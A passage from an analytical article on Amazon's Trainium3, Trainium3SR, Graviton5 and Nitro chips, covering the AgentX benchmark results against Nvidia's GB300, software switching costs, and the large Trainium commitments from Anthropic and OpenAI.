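Trainium3SR is Amazon's more drastic answer to the decode problem. It pairs Trainium3 with a new chip that keeps its data in SRAM instead of fetching it from HBM. Trainium3 handles prefill, which is limited by arithmetic, then passes the work over the network to the SRAM chip, which generates the tokens.

Dotson reports that Ergo produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 and up to 2,200 with Trainium3SR. Amazon designed Ergo and the chip together, so other models may not gain as much. Trainium3SR is in limited preview, with more capacity due over the next few months.

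At 2,200 tokens a second, the system has 0.45 milliseconds for each token. Enough HBM chips reading in parallel could in principle provide the bandwidth to supply the weights in that time, but the delays are harder to remove. In a model with 60 layers and two exchanges per layer, each exchange would have to finish in under four microseconds. Each read from HBM adds a further delay, and on-chip memory responds much faster.

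In return, Trainium3SR has less memory capacity. An ordinary SRAM cell needs six transistors to store one bit, while the memory in an HBM stack needs one transistor and a capacitor. The state buffers of a Trainium3 chip hold 256 MiB in total, less than a five-hundredth of its HBM. With 4-bit weights, Ergo would fit into the HBM of four Trainium3 chips, but would need the state buffers of more than 2,000. A chip devoted to SRAM can hold more than 256 MiB, but still far less than HBM can, so a large model needs many more chips.

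Long conversations make the shortage worse. The technical blogger manishklach writes that, during decode, SRAM best suits the feed-forward layers, which include a model's experts and whose weights have a fixed size. The attention layers are a less certain fit because they read the KV cache, which grows with the length of the conversation.

The split also reduces flexibility. An ordinary Trainium3 can switch between training, prefill and decode as demand changes, while the new chip is useful mainly for decode and may sit idle when the mix of work shifts. The system will presumably appeal to customers who will pay more for a fast answer. When nobody is waiting for the result, an HBM chip serving many users at once is likely to be cheaper.

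### Graviton5, Nitro and the demand for CPUs

Coding agents are the obvious use for fast decode because they generate a lot of text between tests. They also need ordinary processors to run the tools they call. In the system AWS presented at re:Invent, according to 智东西, Trainium3 or Trainium4 processes the prompt, Trainium3SR generates the tokens and Graviton5 runs the tools.

Graviton5 has 192 cores, twice as many as Graviton4, and TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometer process. Amazon (2025) says it performs up to 25% better than Graviton4, with larger gains for some work, such as 35% for web applications. Much of the redesign, as in Trainium, aims to reduce the time spent waiting for data. The chip's largest cache is five times the size of Graviton4's, so each core has 2.6 times as much cache, and messages between cores take up to a third less time. Amazon made the first Graviton5 machines generally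 available in June 2026.

Faster accelerators make CPU speed more important. Suppose an agent writes 4,000 tokens of code and then spends five seconds testing it on a CPU. At 400 tokens a second, writing takes ten seconds and the test is a third of the total time. At 2,200 tokens a second, writing takes less than two seconds and the test is nearly three-quarters of the total. Any further speed-up then has to come mostly from the CPU.

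Reinforcement learning multiplies this work because the model attempts each task many times. A training run might have 50,000 attempts at programming tasks in progress, each in its own two-core virtual machine. That would occupy 100,000 cores, or about 520 Graviton5 chips, although Intel and AMD processors can run the same tests. If there are too few CPUs, expensive accelerators sit idle until the scores arrive. The accelerators alternate between generating attempts and updating the model. Trainium can do both jobs, so AWS argues that customers can move chips between the two as needed.

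Nitro cards carry the traffic between all these machines. In most Trainium3 servers, two chips share one sixth-generation card, which carries 400 gigabits a second. With half of that capacity, a chip would need 0.2 seconds to send a 5-gigabyte KV cache from prefill to decode. The new Nitro V7 carries up to 1.6 terabits a second, four times as much as the sixth generation. Garman said it also handles ten times as many messages, which should help when many chips exchange small results.

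Nitro also keeps customers separate from one another, which matters for agents because they run code that a model has just written and nobody has reviewed. On Graviton5 machines, Amazon has added the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small piece of software that keeps virtual machines separate. Amazon has proved mathematically that the engine's code behaves as specified, and says it will let customers examine the code and the proofs.

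## Does Trainium do more work per dollar than Nvidia's chips?

In a test that SemiAnalysis published in November 2026, Trainium3 did about twice as much work as Nvidia's GB300 for each dollar that a large cloud company spends on owning and running the chips. The two chips each did about the same amount of work, so the lead comes almost entirely from Trainium3's lower cost. AWS's customers benefit only to the extent that Amazon passes the savings on to them, and some would first have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips.

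### Amazon's own claims

Amazon usually says that Trainium offers 30% to 40% better price-performance than comparable GPUs. It was most precise when it released Trainium2 in December 2024, comparing machines containing that chip with AWS's P5e and P5en machines, which use Nvidia's H200. That comparison doesn't cover Nvidia's GB300, which is newer and much faster. In February 2026, Jassy said that Trainium3 offered 40% better price-performance than its predecessor, Trainium2.

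A lead of 30% to 40% in work per dollar means the same work costs 23% to 29% less on Trainium. AWS sets the rental prices of both its Trainium and GPU machines, so the lead can change even if the chips don't. If AWS cut the price of its GPU machines by a quarter, a lead of one third would disappear.

Amazon's evidence comes mostly from its customers. In its December 2025 release on Trainium3, Amazon said that companies including Anthropic and Ricoh were cutting training costs by up to 50% compared with alternatives. AWS advertised "up to 50% cost-to-train savings over comparable Amazon EC2 instances" for machines with the first Trainium. Outsiders cannot rerun either comparison without knowing which machines and models were used as the baseline.

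AWS also says that a Trainium3 UltraServer can match or exceed the total throughput of Nvidia systems with 72 GPUs. The largest UltraServer has 144 chips, so it could match those systems with half the throughput per chip.

The October claim that customers had saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter is even less useful for a comparison with Nvidia, because it covers Graviton as well as Trainium, and Graviton customers would otherwise have rented Intel or AMD processors. The savings also depend on what customers would have paid without Amazon's chips, which nobody can observe. If Amazon estimated that amount from its own price-performance ratios, the $2 billion figure just restates those ratios in dollars.

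### The AgentX test

In August 2026, SemiAnalysis added a test for coding agents, AgentX, to its open-source benchmark, InferenceX. Older inference tests send a chip separate prompts of a fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, but coding agents resend the whole conversation every time they act.

To imitate this, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) uses records of 393 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, from inside SemiAnalysis. The text is anonymized, but whatever repeated from one request to the next still repeats. Software then replays the requests on their original schedule, with different numbers of simulated users at the same time.

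The median request has about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026). About 44% of the sessions start sub-agents, which are short-lived helpers with their own conversations. Most of the input repeats earlier text, so a system that has kept its intermediate results in the KV cache can skip most of the prefill work. Performance on the test therefore depends heavily on how well a system stores and moves those results, as well as on how fast it calculates.

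Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results on 25 November. The test used GLM-5.2/5.3, an open-weight model with 744 billion weights from the Chinese company Z.ai. Version 5.3 is version 5.2 with further training. The test used 4-bit weights and ran the model on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models to many users. SemiAnalysis compared the Trainium3 UltraServer with Nvidia's B300, AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs joined by fast links.

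SemiAnalysis converts speed into work per dollar by estimating what each chip costs per hour for a hyperscaler, a very large cloud company that owns its hardware and buys in volume. Its estimates are $1.05 for Trainium3, $2.31 for the GB300, $2.26 for the B300 and $1.50 for the MI355X. According to SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar*, the GB300 and MI355X figures come from the firm's model of cloud costs and its July 2026 pricing surveys.

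The same page lists the GB300's cost as about $0.04 per million tokens when each user receives 140 tokens a second. At that price, a dollar pays for 25 million tokens, or roughly 175 requests of the median size. Trainium3 produced 1.98 times as many tokens per dollar at this speed, so a dollar would pay for nearly 350 requests. On AMD's chip, at $0.22 per million tokens, it would pay for about 32.

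### Where 2.28 times and 4% come from

An operator who puts more users on each chip gets more tokens per dollar, but each answer arrives more slowly. SemiAnalysis measures the same hardware at many settings and draws a curve through the best ones, with speed per user on one axis and tokens per dollar on the other. The speed is a 90th-percentile figure, meaning roughly that nine out of ten requests run at least that fast.

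SemiAnalysis compares chips at the same speed per user. Otherwise, according to its *GLM 5.3 744B*, a chip could win on throughput while being "unusably slow" for each user.

Faisal reported Trainium3's lead per dollar at four speeds. Dividing each lead by 2.2, the ratio of the two chips' hourly costs, gives the comparison per chip.

| Tokens a second per user | Work per dollar (GB300 = 1) | Work per chip (GB300 = 1) |
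|---|---|---|
| About 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| About 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| About 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| About 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

"Up to 2.28 times" is the best of these four results. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) does not explain what its 4% figure measures. The figure matches Trainium3's lead per chip at about 250 tokens a second, so both numbers probably describe results at that speed, with the 2.28 including the difference in cost and the 4% leaving it out. At the other three speeds, the GB300 did slightly more work per chip.

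Trainium3 could still do more work per dollar than the GB300 even if the cost estimates were far off. At 140 tokens a second, the two chips would be equal only if an hour of Trainium3 cost about $2.08, twice SemiAnalysis's estimate.

The near-tie per chip is more surprising than the lead per dollar, because the GB300 has much stronger specifications. Its memory bandwidth is about 8 terabytes a second, compared with 4.9 for Trainium3, and it can do about six times as much 4-bit arithmetic. Faisal reports that SemiAnalysis credited the result to wide expert parallelism, which spreads a mixture-of-experts model's experts over many chips. Trainium3 can also reach full memory speed with small transfers, which probably helped.

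The tie also suggests that Nvidia's system had more unused capacity, and better software might recover some of it. Rankings on AgentX can change quickly. In August, AMD's MI355X was level with Nvidia's B200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, until Nvidia and Inferact, a company that works on vLLM, improved vLLM and put the B200 ahead. But software would have to roughly double the GB300's output for the system to match Trainium3 on cost.

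A different model could also change the result. On MiniMax M3, a smaller mixture-of-experts model, Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's B200 and B300 servers did more work per dollar than its 72-GPU racks. The software for spreading that model over many chips was poorly tuned, so the racks' fast links did not improve performance enough to justify their extra cost. Trainium3's UltraServer depends on the same kind of software.

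### The wait for the first token

The curve covers the time an answer takes to finish once it has begun, but not the user's wait for it to begin. EconoTimes reported that, at peak performance, the 90th-percentile delay before the first token was 4.5 seconds on Trainium3 and 1.8 seconds on Nvidia's GB300.

For a coding agent, this difference can matter more than generation speed. The median answer of 444 tokens takes about 1.8 seconds to generate at 250 tokens a second. Adding the 90th-percentile first-token delays brings the total to 6.3 seconds on Trainium3 and 3.6 seconds on the GB300. Over 40 such steps, an agent would take nearly two minutes longer on Trainium3. The usual gap is smaller because most requests have shorter delays.

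Chen and colleagues judged Trainium3 "very competitive" on total time per request across the whole curve, but said the delay before the first token needed improvement. Quilici and colleagues say most production systems for agents keep the 90th-percentile delay between 0.2 and 5 seconds, so 4.5 seconds is acceptable but close to the limit. The delay would hardly matter for work that runs overnight.

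Part of the delay may come from prefill, which depends on arithmetic. Trainium3 gains no speed there from 4-bit numbers, while the GB300 gains a lot. Queues can also add to the delay, because new requests wait longer when an operator puts more users on each chip.

An experimental SemiAnalysis measure combines the two waits by dividing the length of an answer by the total time it takes. In the example above, Trainium3 would score about 71 tokens a second and the GB300 about 124. SemiAnalysis used this measure for the same model in August, when AMD's chip beat the GB300 on part of the curve. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* cautions that a buyer should check such a win against the separate curves for speed and first-token delay, which is good advice for Trainium3's result too.

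### Whose dollar?

The $1.05 for an hour of Trainium3 is Amazon's estimated cost, and Amazon rents the chip out for more. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B NVIDIA Blackwell* page lists ownership costs and retail rental prices as separate tiers. When SemiAnalysis tested Google's AI chip, the TPU, in September, it likewise considered both Google's internal cost and the cost to an outside customer. Its *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) reports up to 50% better performance per dollar for the TPU than for Nvidia's B200 and B300.

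A customer can ignore Amazon's costs and compare rents. At 140 tokens a second, Trainium3 does 90% of the GB300's work per chip, so it is the better deal only if AWS charges less than 90% of the GB300's rent. To give the customer 30% to 40% more work per dollar, AWS would have to charge about 64% to 69% of the GB300's rent. SemiAnalysis puts Amazon's cost at 45%, so Amazon could offer that discount and still keep part of the advantage.

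### How independent is the result?

Amazon submitted the Trainium3 results, and engineers from Annapurna Labs helped SemiAnalysis check its experiments. Faisal reports that SemiAnalysis calls the numbers an "official preview", which may change as it continues to validate them.

Engineers from Nvidia and AMD also contributed to AgentX, and both companies tune software for their own chips. SemiAnalysis has published the replay data and the code, which makes an unrealistic setup harder to hide. Still, a customer with fewer specialists may not reach the same speeds. Xie and colleagues wrote in December that Amazon had "finally proven itself", but they also work for SemiAnalysis and relied on the same test.

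The research group Epoch AI compares chips by dividing their computing performance by the money spent on them. For the last quarter of 2025, Trainium2 scored 4.38, about 1.9 times the 2.33 scored by Nvidia's GB300. Nvidia's older H100 and H200 scored 1.00. Google's TPU v6e scored higher than Trainium2, at 5.88.

Epoch AI's score for Trainium2 is far above the 1.3 to 1.4 times advantage over the H200 that Amazon claimed, but the two figures measure different things. Epoch AI compares a chip's maximum computing power with the chip's cost. An AWS customer pays for a whole running machine, including power, buildings and Amazon's profit, and never uses all of the chip's computing power.

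Epoch AI has since built an index for inference that compares chips on memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that inference can improve much more from one chip to another than raw computing speed suggests. The AgentX result supports looking beyond arithmetic. Trainium3 roughly matched the GB300 in that test, though it should have been about six times slower judging by 4-bit arithmetic alone and about 1.6 times slower judging by memory bandwidth.

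A university benchmark may eventually offer a check from outside the industry. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) describes a test of agent workloads by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London, funded by a British government research agency. It covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Tenstorrent and Cerebras, but the announcement does not mention Trainium. The researchers say the cheapest chip and the fastest "are rarely the same". That was also true in AgentX, where Trainium3 did the same work for less money but the GB300 produced its first token sooner.

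### Nvidia's newer chip

Chen and colleagues report that only Vera Rubin, the generation after the GB300, beat Trainium3 per dollar along the whole curve. Faisal says that Vera Rubin was not part of the November comparison, and that it produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3 according to Nvidia's own numbers on the same dashboard.

In August, three months before Amazon's chip appeared on AgentX, Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reported that Vera Rubin delivered up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt and 35 times lower costs per token. Nvidia measured both with the AgentX workload on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The results were still awaiting SemiAnalysis's review, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA*.

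Those figures look much bigger than the later one. If Vera Rubin does 3.3 times as much work per dollar as Trainium3, and Trainium3 does about twice as much as the GB300, then Vera Rubin does roughly seven times as much as the GB300, far less than 35. The two comparisons used different models, and an "up to" figure comes from the most favorable point on the curve. At very high speeds, an older system can serve so few users that almost any newer one looks dozens of times better.

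Even at 3.3 times, Vera Rubin reverses the result for a company that can get enough of it. Amazon expects to release Trainium4 in the second half of 2027, so Trainium3 will have to compete with Vera Rubin until then. Buyers also have to consider power, which Quilici and colleagues call a critical constraint on data centers. A company that cannot get more electricity may prefer the chip that does the most work per megawatt, even at a higher price.

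### CUDA and the cost of switching

Most AI software was written for Nvidia's chips first. CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, is its platform for programming its GPUs. It includes a way of writing code, a compiler, and libraries of fast, well-tested routines for common jobs such as multiplying matrices or exchanging data between chips. Nvidia has added to CUDA for nearly 20 years and officially supports it only on its own hardware.

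Few AI researchers write CUDA code themselves. They mostly use PyTorch, an open-source Python toolkit for building and training models. PyTorch calls CUDA's routines when the program runs on an Nvidia GPU. In principle, another company can supply its own routines without changing the researcher's program. Much of the cost of switching depends on how well that works in practice.

Amazon's older method relied on PyTorch/XLA, which connects PyTorch to XLA, a compiler originally from Google. On a GPU, PyTorch normally works in "eager" mode, carrying out each operation as the program reaches it, so a researcher who suspects a mistake can stop after any line and look at the numbers. PyTorch/XLA instead recorded operations until it had a whole block, then compiled and ran the block.

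This can produce fast code, but it makes experiments awkward. An error may appear far from the line that caused it, and researchers may have to wait for the compiler again after a small change to the model. They also had to put special markers in their programs to show where each block ended. Chen and Patel (2026) call converting GPU programs in this way "a massive turnoff" in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*.

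PyTorch/XLA also lacked PyTorch's standard tools for dividing a model among many chips, so users had to learn a separate set. Large-scale training depends on such tools, and a research group may have spent years writing code that uses the standard ones.

These problems mattered less for inference. A company that serves a model can adapt it to Trainium once and then run it for months. Researchers who train models may try dozens of variants of a design, any of which could need an operation that Amazon's software handled badly. Chen and Patel say this is why Trainium was historically a good fit for inference and a poor one for research.

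TorchNeuron, Amazon's replacement, makes Trainium a normal PyTorch device. It supports eager mode, PyTorch's own compiler and the standard tools for using many chips at once. In theory, most programs need only one change, replacing "cuda" with "neuron" where they name the device. To help build it, AWS hired the engineer who had led Google's similar effort for the TPU.

The one-word change will not be enough for every program. Some teams speed up the steps that take the most computing time by writing their own kernels, which are small routines tuned for one kind of chip. A kernel written in CUDA will not run on Trainium, so somebody has to rewrite it for a chip that works in tiles instead of threads.

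### Trying to train on Trainium3

According to Chen and Patel's article of 23 October, SemiAnalysis's engineers spent a couple of weeks trying the new TorchNeuron software on Trainium3 racks with TorchTitan, PyTorch's toolkit for training large models. The engineers called the experience "great", but they ran into "a couple of bugs" and judged the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem".

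Even a small number of bugs can matter a lot in training. A crash loses the team a few hours, but if the program keeps running and calculates something slightly wrong, the team may not notice until it has trained a bad model for weeks. Thousands of companies have already found and reported such errors in CUDA, while Trainium's new software has had far fewer users.

Amazon uses up to 80,000 physical processor cores to catch errors itself through automated quality control, according to Chen and Patel. They say AI coding agents are also helping its engineers move quickly. Chen and Patel had struggled to persuade other chip companies to provide even a reasonably stable set of test machines.

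Chen and Patel also rated Neuron Explorer, Amazon's profiler, "way better than both Nvidia's and AMD's". A profiler records what each part of a chip is doing at every moment, so programmers can find out why a program is slow. Profilers mainly help specialists, but a good one could shorten the work of rewriting kernels.

Switching is easiest for customers who never touch the chip's software, such as those who use models through Bedrock and leave that work to Amazon. Customers who serve a popular open-weight model with vLLM, as in the AgentX test, may not need to change much if Amazon has already adapted that model. New models can be a problem because, as SemiAnalysis noted in its TPU article, vLLM's developers concentrate on getting them to run on Nvidia's chips on the day they come out.

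For everyone else, whether to switch depends largely on how much computing they buy. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on GPUs, and Trainium really offers 30% better price-performance. The same work would cost about $7.7 million, a saving of $2.3 million a year. If adapting the software took five engineers six months and cost $1 million, the company would recover the money in a little over five months. A company that spent $500,000 a year on GPUs and the same $1 million on adapting its software would save only about $115,000 a year. It would need almost nine years to recover the money, longer than the chips are likely to last.

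## Who has committed to the chips?

The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the biggest buyers of computing, have made by far the largest commitments to Trainium that Amazon has announced. In 2026, each promised AWS at least $100 billion in new spending over eight to ten years. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in both companies, so some of that spending is arguably funded by Amazon itself.

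### Anthropic and Project Rainier

Anthropic has worked with Amazon since 2023. In October 2025, the two companies launched Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. According to Amazon, it was the largest AI cluster in the world at the time. Anthropic uses it to train new versions of Claude and run existing ones.

By April 2026, Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium2 chips. They may not all be in the Rainier cluster, which Amazon still described that month as having nearly half a million.

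The two companies signed a much larger agreement in April. Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to AWS technologies and secured up to five gigawatts of computing capacity. The agreement covers tens of millions of Graviton cores as well as Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, with an option to buy later Trainium generations. Even 20 million cores would require more than 100,000 Graviton5 chips. Anthropic expected nearly one gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of 2026, so most of the five gigawatts would come later.

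Anthropic also influences the chips' design. Amazon says its engineers talk with Anthropic's almost daily about everything from low-level software tuning to the architecture of future chips.

### OpenAI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, committed in February 2026 to use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity through AWS. It plans to use the chips for Frontier, its platform for companies that run teams of AI agents, and for other work. The commitment covers Trainium3 and Trainium4, according to Converge Digest.

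OpenAI already had a $38 billion agreement with AWS, and GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that the new deal added $100 billion over eight years. Amazon has not said how much of the combined $138 billion is for Trainium. Amazon said in April that OpenAI's use of the two gigawatts would start to ramp up in 2027, so July's $25 billion run rate probably includes little or nothing from it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
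|---|---|---|
| Date of agreement | April 2026 | February 2026 |
| New spending promised to AWS | More than $100 billion over ten years | $100 billion over eight years |
| Capacity | Up to 5 gigawatts | About 2 gigawatts of Trainium |
| Amazon's earlier investment | $8 billion | None announced |
| Amazon's new initial investment | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| Amazon's further, conditional investment | Up to $20 billion | $35 billion |

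### What a gigawatt buys

A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear power plant. When used to measure computing capacity, it is the amount of electricity the machines can draw, and it doesn't fix the number of chips or their speed. The unit suits long contracts because power is often the scarcest resource and a ten-year agreement will cover chips that engineers have not yet designed.

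Converting gigawatts to chips requires estimating how much power each chip uses, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling. At a hypothetical 1,000 watts per chip, one gigawatt would run a million chips. OpenAI's commitment would then be two million chips and Anthropic's as many as five million. At 2,000 watts per chip, both numbers would halve.

A gigawatt of newer chips may contain fewer chips than a gigawatt of older ones and still do more arithmetic. If Trainium4 meets its target of twice Trainium3's power efficiency, it will do about twice as much arithmetic per gigawatt as Trainium3, regardless of the number of chips.

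The dollar and gigawatt figures in Anthropic's commitment correspond to different amounts of computing. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.05 an hour, a Trainium3 chip costs Amazon about $9,200 a year to own and run. At 1,000 watts per chip, five gigawatts would power five million chips, which would cost $46 billion a year. $100 billion would therefore pay for little more than two years of the full capacity, even if Amazon made no profit. At 2,000 watts per chip, it would pay for a little over four years. The figures probably differ because "more than $100 billion" is a minimum and "up to" five gigawatts is a maximum. Anthropic could spend far more than $100 billion or use far less than five gigawatts.

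### The $225 billion in commitments

On the April earnings call, Jassy said that Amazon had "over $225 billion in revenue commitments for Trainium". Taken literally, that figure excludes Graviton and Nitro. He did not say what period the commitments cover, but the agreements with the two labs run for eight and ten years, so most of the money is presumably due over a similar period. Spread evenly over nine years, it would come to $25 billion a year. Payments will probably start lower and rise as Amazon builds more capacity.

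The AWS backlog is broader, since it includes customers' long-term contracts for storage, databases and Nvidia GPUs as well as for Amazon's chips. In July, Amazon reported a backlog of $496 billion, 2.5 times as large as a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger*. By the end of September, it had reached $578 billion.

EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026) reports that the September figure covers contracts with original terms of more than a year. Their average remaining life, weighted by contract size, is 6.1 years. The total relates mainly to AWS, though the filing covers all of Amazon.

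The $225 billion is presumably part of the backlog, so adding the two would count the same contracts twice. It equals 45% of July's backlog and 39% of September's. Those shares are rough because the Trainium figure dates from April and has probably grown, and Amazon has not said whether it calculates the two figures the same way.

Amazon records revenue as customers use its computing, so neither figure is revenue. Suppose a company agrees to spend $10 billion on AWS over ten years. The backlog rises by $10 billion when it signs, but revenue does not change. If the company uses $300 million of computing in the first year, Amazon records $300 million in revenue and the backlog falls to $9.7 billion. The revenue will come late if Amazon finishes a data center late, and some of it may never come if the customer runs out of money.

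In October, Amazon said that revenue commitments for Trainium and Graviton together had grown more than twentyfold in a year, according to 鲍, but it did not give the totals. If the latest total was close to $225 billion, the figure a year earlier was at most about $11 billion. The two $100 billion agreements that the labs signed in between could account for nearly all of the increase. Without them, commitments would total $25 billion, a little more than twice the earlier figure. Commitments from other customers may have grown faster than that, since the latest total also includes Graviton and is probably higher than April's.

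### How much demand comes from everyone else?

Amazon does not disclose how much of the $225 billion comes from each customer. If the labs' $200 billion were all for Trainium, the labs would account for 89% of the total. But Anthropic's agreement includes Graviton, and OpenAI's may include other AWS services. If a quarter of the labs' money went to other products, their share would be $150 billion, or two-thirds. Across these two cases, other customers would have committed between $25 billion and $75 billion to Trainium. That amount would be smaller if the $225 billion also includes part of OpenAI's earlier $38 billion agreement.

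Chip counts also suggest that a few customers dominate. Amazon said in April that it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous twelve months, and that more than half were Trainium. That implies at least 1.05 million Trainium chips, and Anthropic alone was using more than one million that month. Some of Anthropic's chips must have been received before that twelve-month period, so its exact share is unknown, but it was clearly very large.

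The other Trainium customers that Amazon named in July include two large companies, Pinterest and Uber. Uber uses Trainium3 to train the AI models behind its rides. The rest are mostly start-ups in fields such as robotics, video, coding, music and gene editing: NEURA Robotics, Odyssey, TwelveLabs, Decart, Poolside, Karakuri, Metagenomi Therapeutics, NetoAI and Splash Music. Amazon gave no amounts for any of these customers.

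Amazon also says that more than 100,000 customers use Trainium, but most of them probably use it through Bedrock. More than 100,000 customers run Claude on AWS, and a company that uses Claude through Bedrock may count as a Trainium customer without having chosen the chip. Part of this demand depends on Anthropic too, because those customers might leave if another cloud offered a better model.

Demand for Graviton appears broader, since nearly all of AWS's largest customers use it. Uber uses Graviton4 to match riders with drivers. Meta has made the largest announced commitment outside the two labs, for tens of millions of Graviton cores, which it will use for the CPU work that AI agents create. In July, Amazon said that revenue commitments for Graviton had nearly tripled in a quarter. Meta's agreement, announced in April, may explain much of the increase.

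Amazon also publishes long lists of new AWS agreements each quarter, but these are poor evidence of demand for its chips. In its October list, Amazon doesn't say which hardware any of the customers will rent, and two of them, Nvidia and Qualcomm, design their own chips.

### Is Amazon paying for its own sales?

The argument that demand for the chips is circular is based on Amazon's investments in the two labs that account for most of the commitments to Trainium. If Amazon invested $5 billion in a lab and the lab spent it all on renting Trainium, AWS would report $5 billion of revenue even though no outside customer had paid anything.

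When Amazon invests in a company that rents its chips, the rent counts as revenue and adds to Amazon's operating income, but the investment doesn't reduce that income because it is not an expense. In the first half of 2026, Amazon spent $39.8 billion on acquisitions, stakes in private companies and similar items, up from $1.7 billion a year earlier.

Amazon could invest up to $33 billion in Anthropic and $50 billion in OpenAI, for a total of $83 billion. That equals about 42% of the $200 billion the labs have newly promised to AWS. Without the conditional payments, Amazon's investment is $28 billion, or 14%. Even if Amazon pays the full $83 billion and the labs spend all of it on AWS, they will need at least $117 billion from other sources.

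The terms of the investments support the objection more than their size does. The further $20 billion for Anthropic depends on commercial milestones. EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI* reports that Amazon's commitment to invest the remaining $35 billion in OpenAI ends if the two companies' collaboration agreement does. EcomCrew, a site for online sellers, relies on GeekWire's reading of filings with the US securities regulator. If that reading is right, OpenAI has a financial reason to stay with AWS apart from the quality of the chips.

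Amazon also profits on paper when the labs become more valuable. In the second quarter of 2026, it recorded $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income, mostly from its investments in Anthropic. That was nearly twice its operating income. It had recorded $16.8 billion of gains on Anthropic in the first quarter. These gains reflect a higher estimated value for Amazon's stake and brought in almost no cash. They are not part of AWS's revenue, so they do not inflate the chip revenue figure.

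The gains can still be circular. GeekWire's report on the April agreement noted that both labs were preparing to go public and wanted to show investors that they had secured enough computing. A large contract with AWS can therefore help raise a lab's valuation, which increases the value of Amazon's stake in the lab.

### Outside money and other suppliers

The main reply to the circularity argument is that the labs have paying customers. In April, Anthropic said its revenue run rate had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Amazon's new $5 billion investment equaled only two months of revenue at that rate. In his shareholder letter the same month, Jassy wrote that OpenAI's run rate was reportedly approaching $30 billion. Some of Anthropic's revenue comes through AWS, but the money comes from the businesses and individuals who use Claude.

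Anthropic also needed the computing capacity. It acknowledged in April that growth had strained its systems and made Claude less reliable at peak hours. This shortage suggests that it wasn't renting chips only to please an investor.

Scarcity also gives Amazon some protection if a lab cuts its spending, because Amazon owns the chips and could rent them to someone else. In October, *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reported that AWS capacity was booked for the rest of the year and most of the next. According to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), Jassy said that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast.

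This protection is weaker than it looks, because the labs' own reservations cause much of the scarcity. If Anthropic or OpenAI gave up several gigawatts, far more capacity would suddenly be for sale. A fall in demand for AI would probably affect the labs and their possible replacements at the same time.

Anthropic's other suppliers are better evidence that it had a choice. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a rush for capacity that included agreements with SpaceX and Google. The deals covered 14.8 gigawatts, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), a Russian summary of the report. If that total includes Amazon's five gigawatts, Amazon accounts for about a third of the power but, at $100 billion, about a fifth of the money. Trainium's lower cost might explain part of the difference,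 but so might the fact that the $100 billion is a minimum and the five gigawatts a maximum.

*앤트로픽 "2045년까지 8천억 달러 규모 AI 인프라 계약"* (정, 2026) is a Korean account of Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public. It reports that Anthropic has agreed to infrastructure deals worth more than $800 billion, some of which run until 2045. The largest is with Broadcom, which develops the TPU with Google. Anthropic will lease $161 billion of equipment from Broadcom over five years and may spend up to $150 billion more on TPUs from 2028. Amazon's $100 billion is about an eighth of the $800 billion, even though Anthropic calls AWS its primary training and cloud provider.

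Anthropic can also get Nvidia's GPUs from several companies, including AWS. Amazon's investment may therefore help explain why Anthropic spends money at AWS, but it does not fully explain why so much of that money goes to Trainium. Anthropic could have pressed for Nvidia's chips if it had found Trainium poor. Still, the companies negotiated the investments alongside the chip commitments, so outsiders cannot tell how much the investments influenced Anthropic's choice.

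Other suppliers have made similar arrangements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) reported another chip deal in July. 정 writes that AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which plans to spend at least $20 billion on AMD's chips. Nvidia joined Amazon in OpenAI's February funding round, and Microsoft has invested in both labs. With several suppliers, Anthropic does not depend on Amazon's money alone, but much of the money in the market still comes from companies that sell computing to the labs.

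The larger risk for Amazon is that the labs have promised more than they can pay. Once all the facilities in Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX are running, the rent alone will be about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic's revenue run rate in April, although its sales have presumably grown since. From 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's founders acknowledged in the filing that their spending might look irresponsibly large at first, but called it bold and reasonable.

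## How large a competitor to Nvidia is Amazon?

Nvidia's data center revenue in its latest quarter was about 17 times what Amazon's chip business brings in per quarter at its $25 billion annual run rate. Amazon looks larger on some other measures, such as the number of chips. It is also one of Nvidia's major customers, and over the next two years it could spend more per quarter on Nvidia's GPUs than its own chips now bring in.

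### The four companies' revenue

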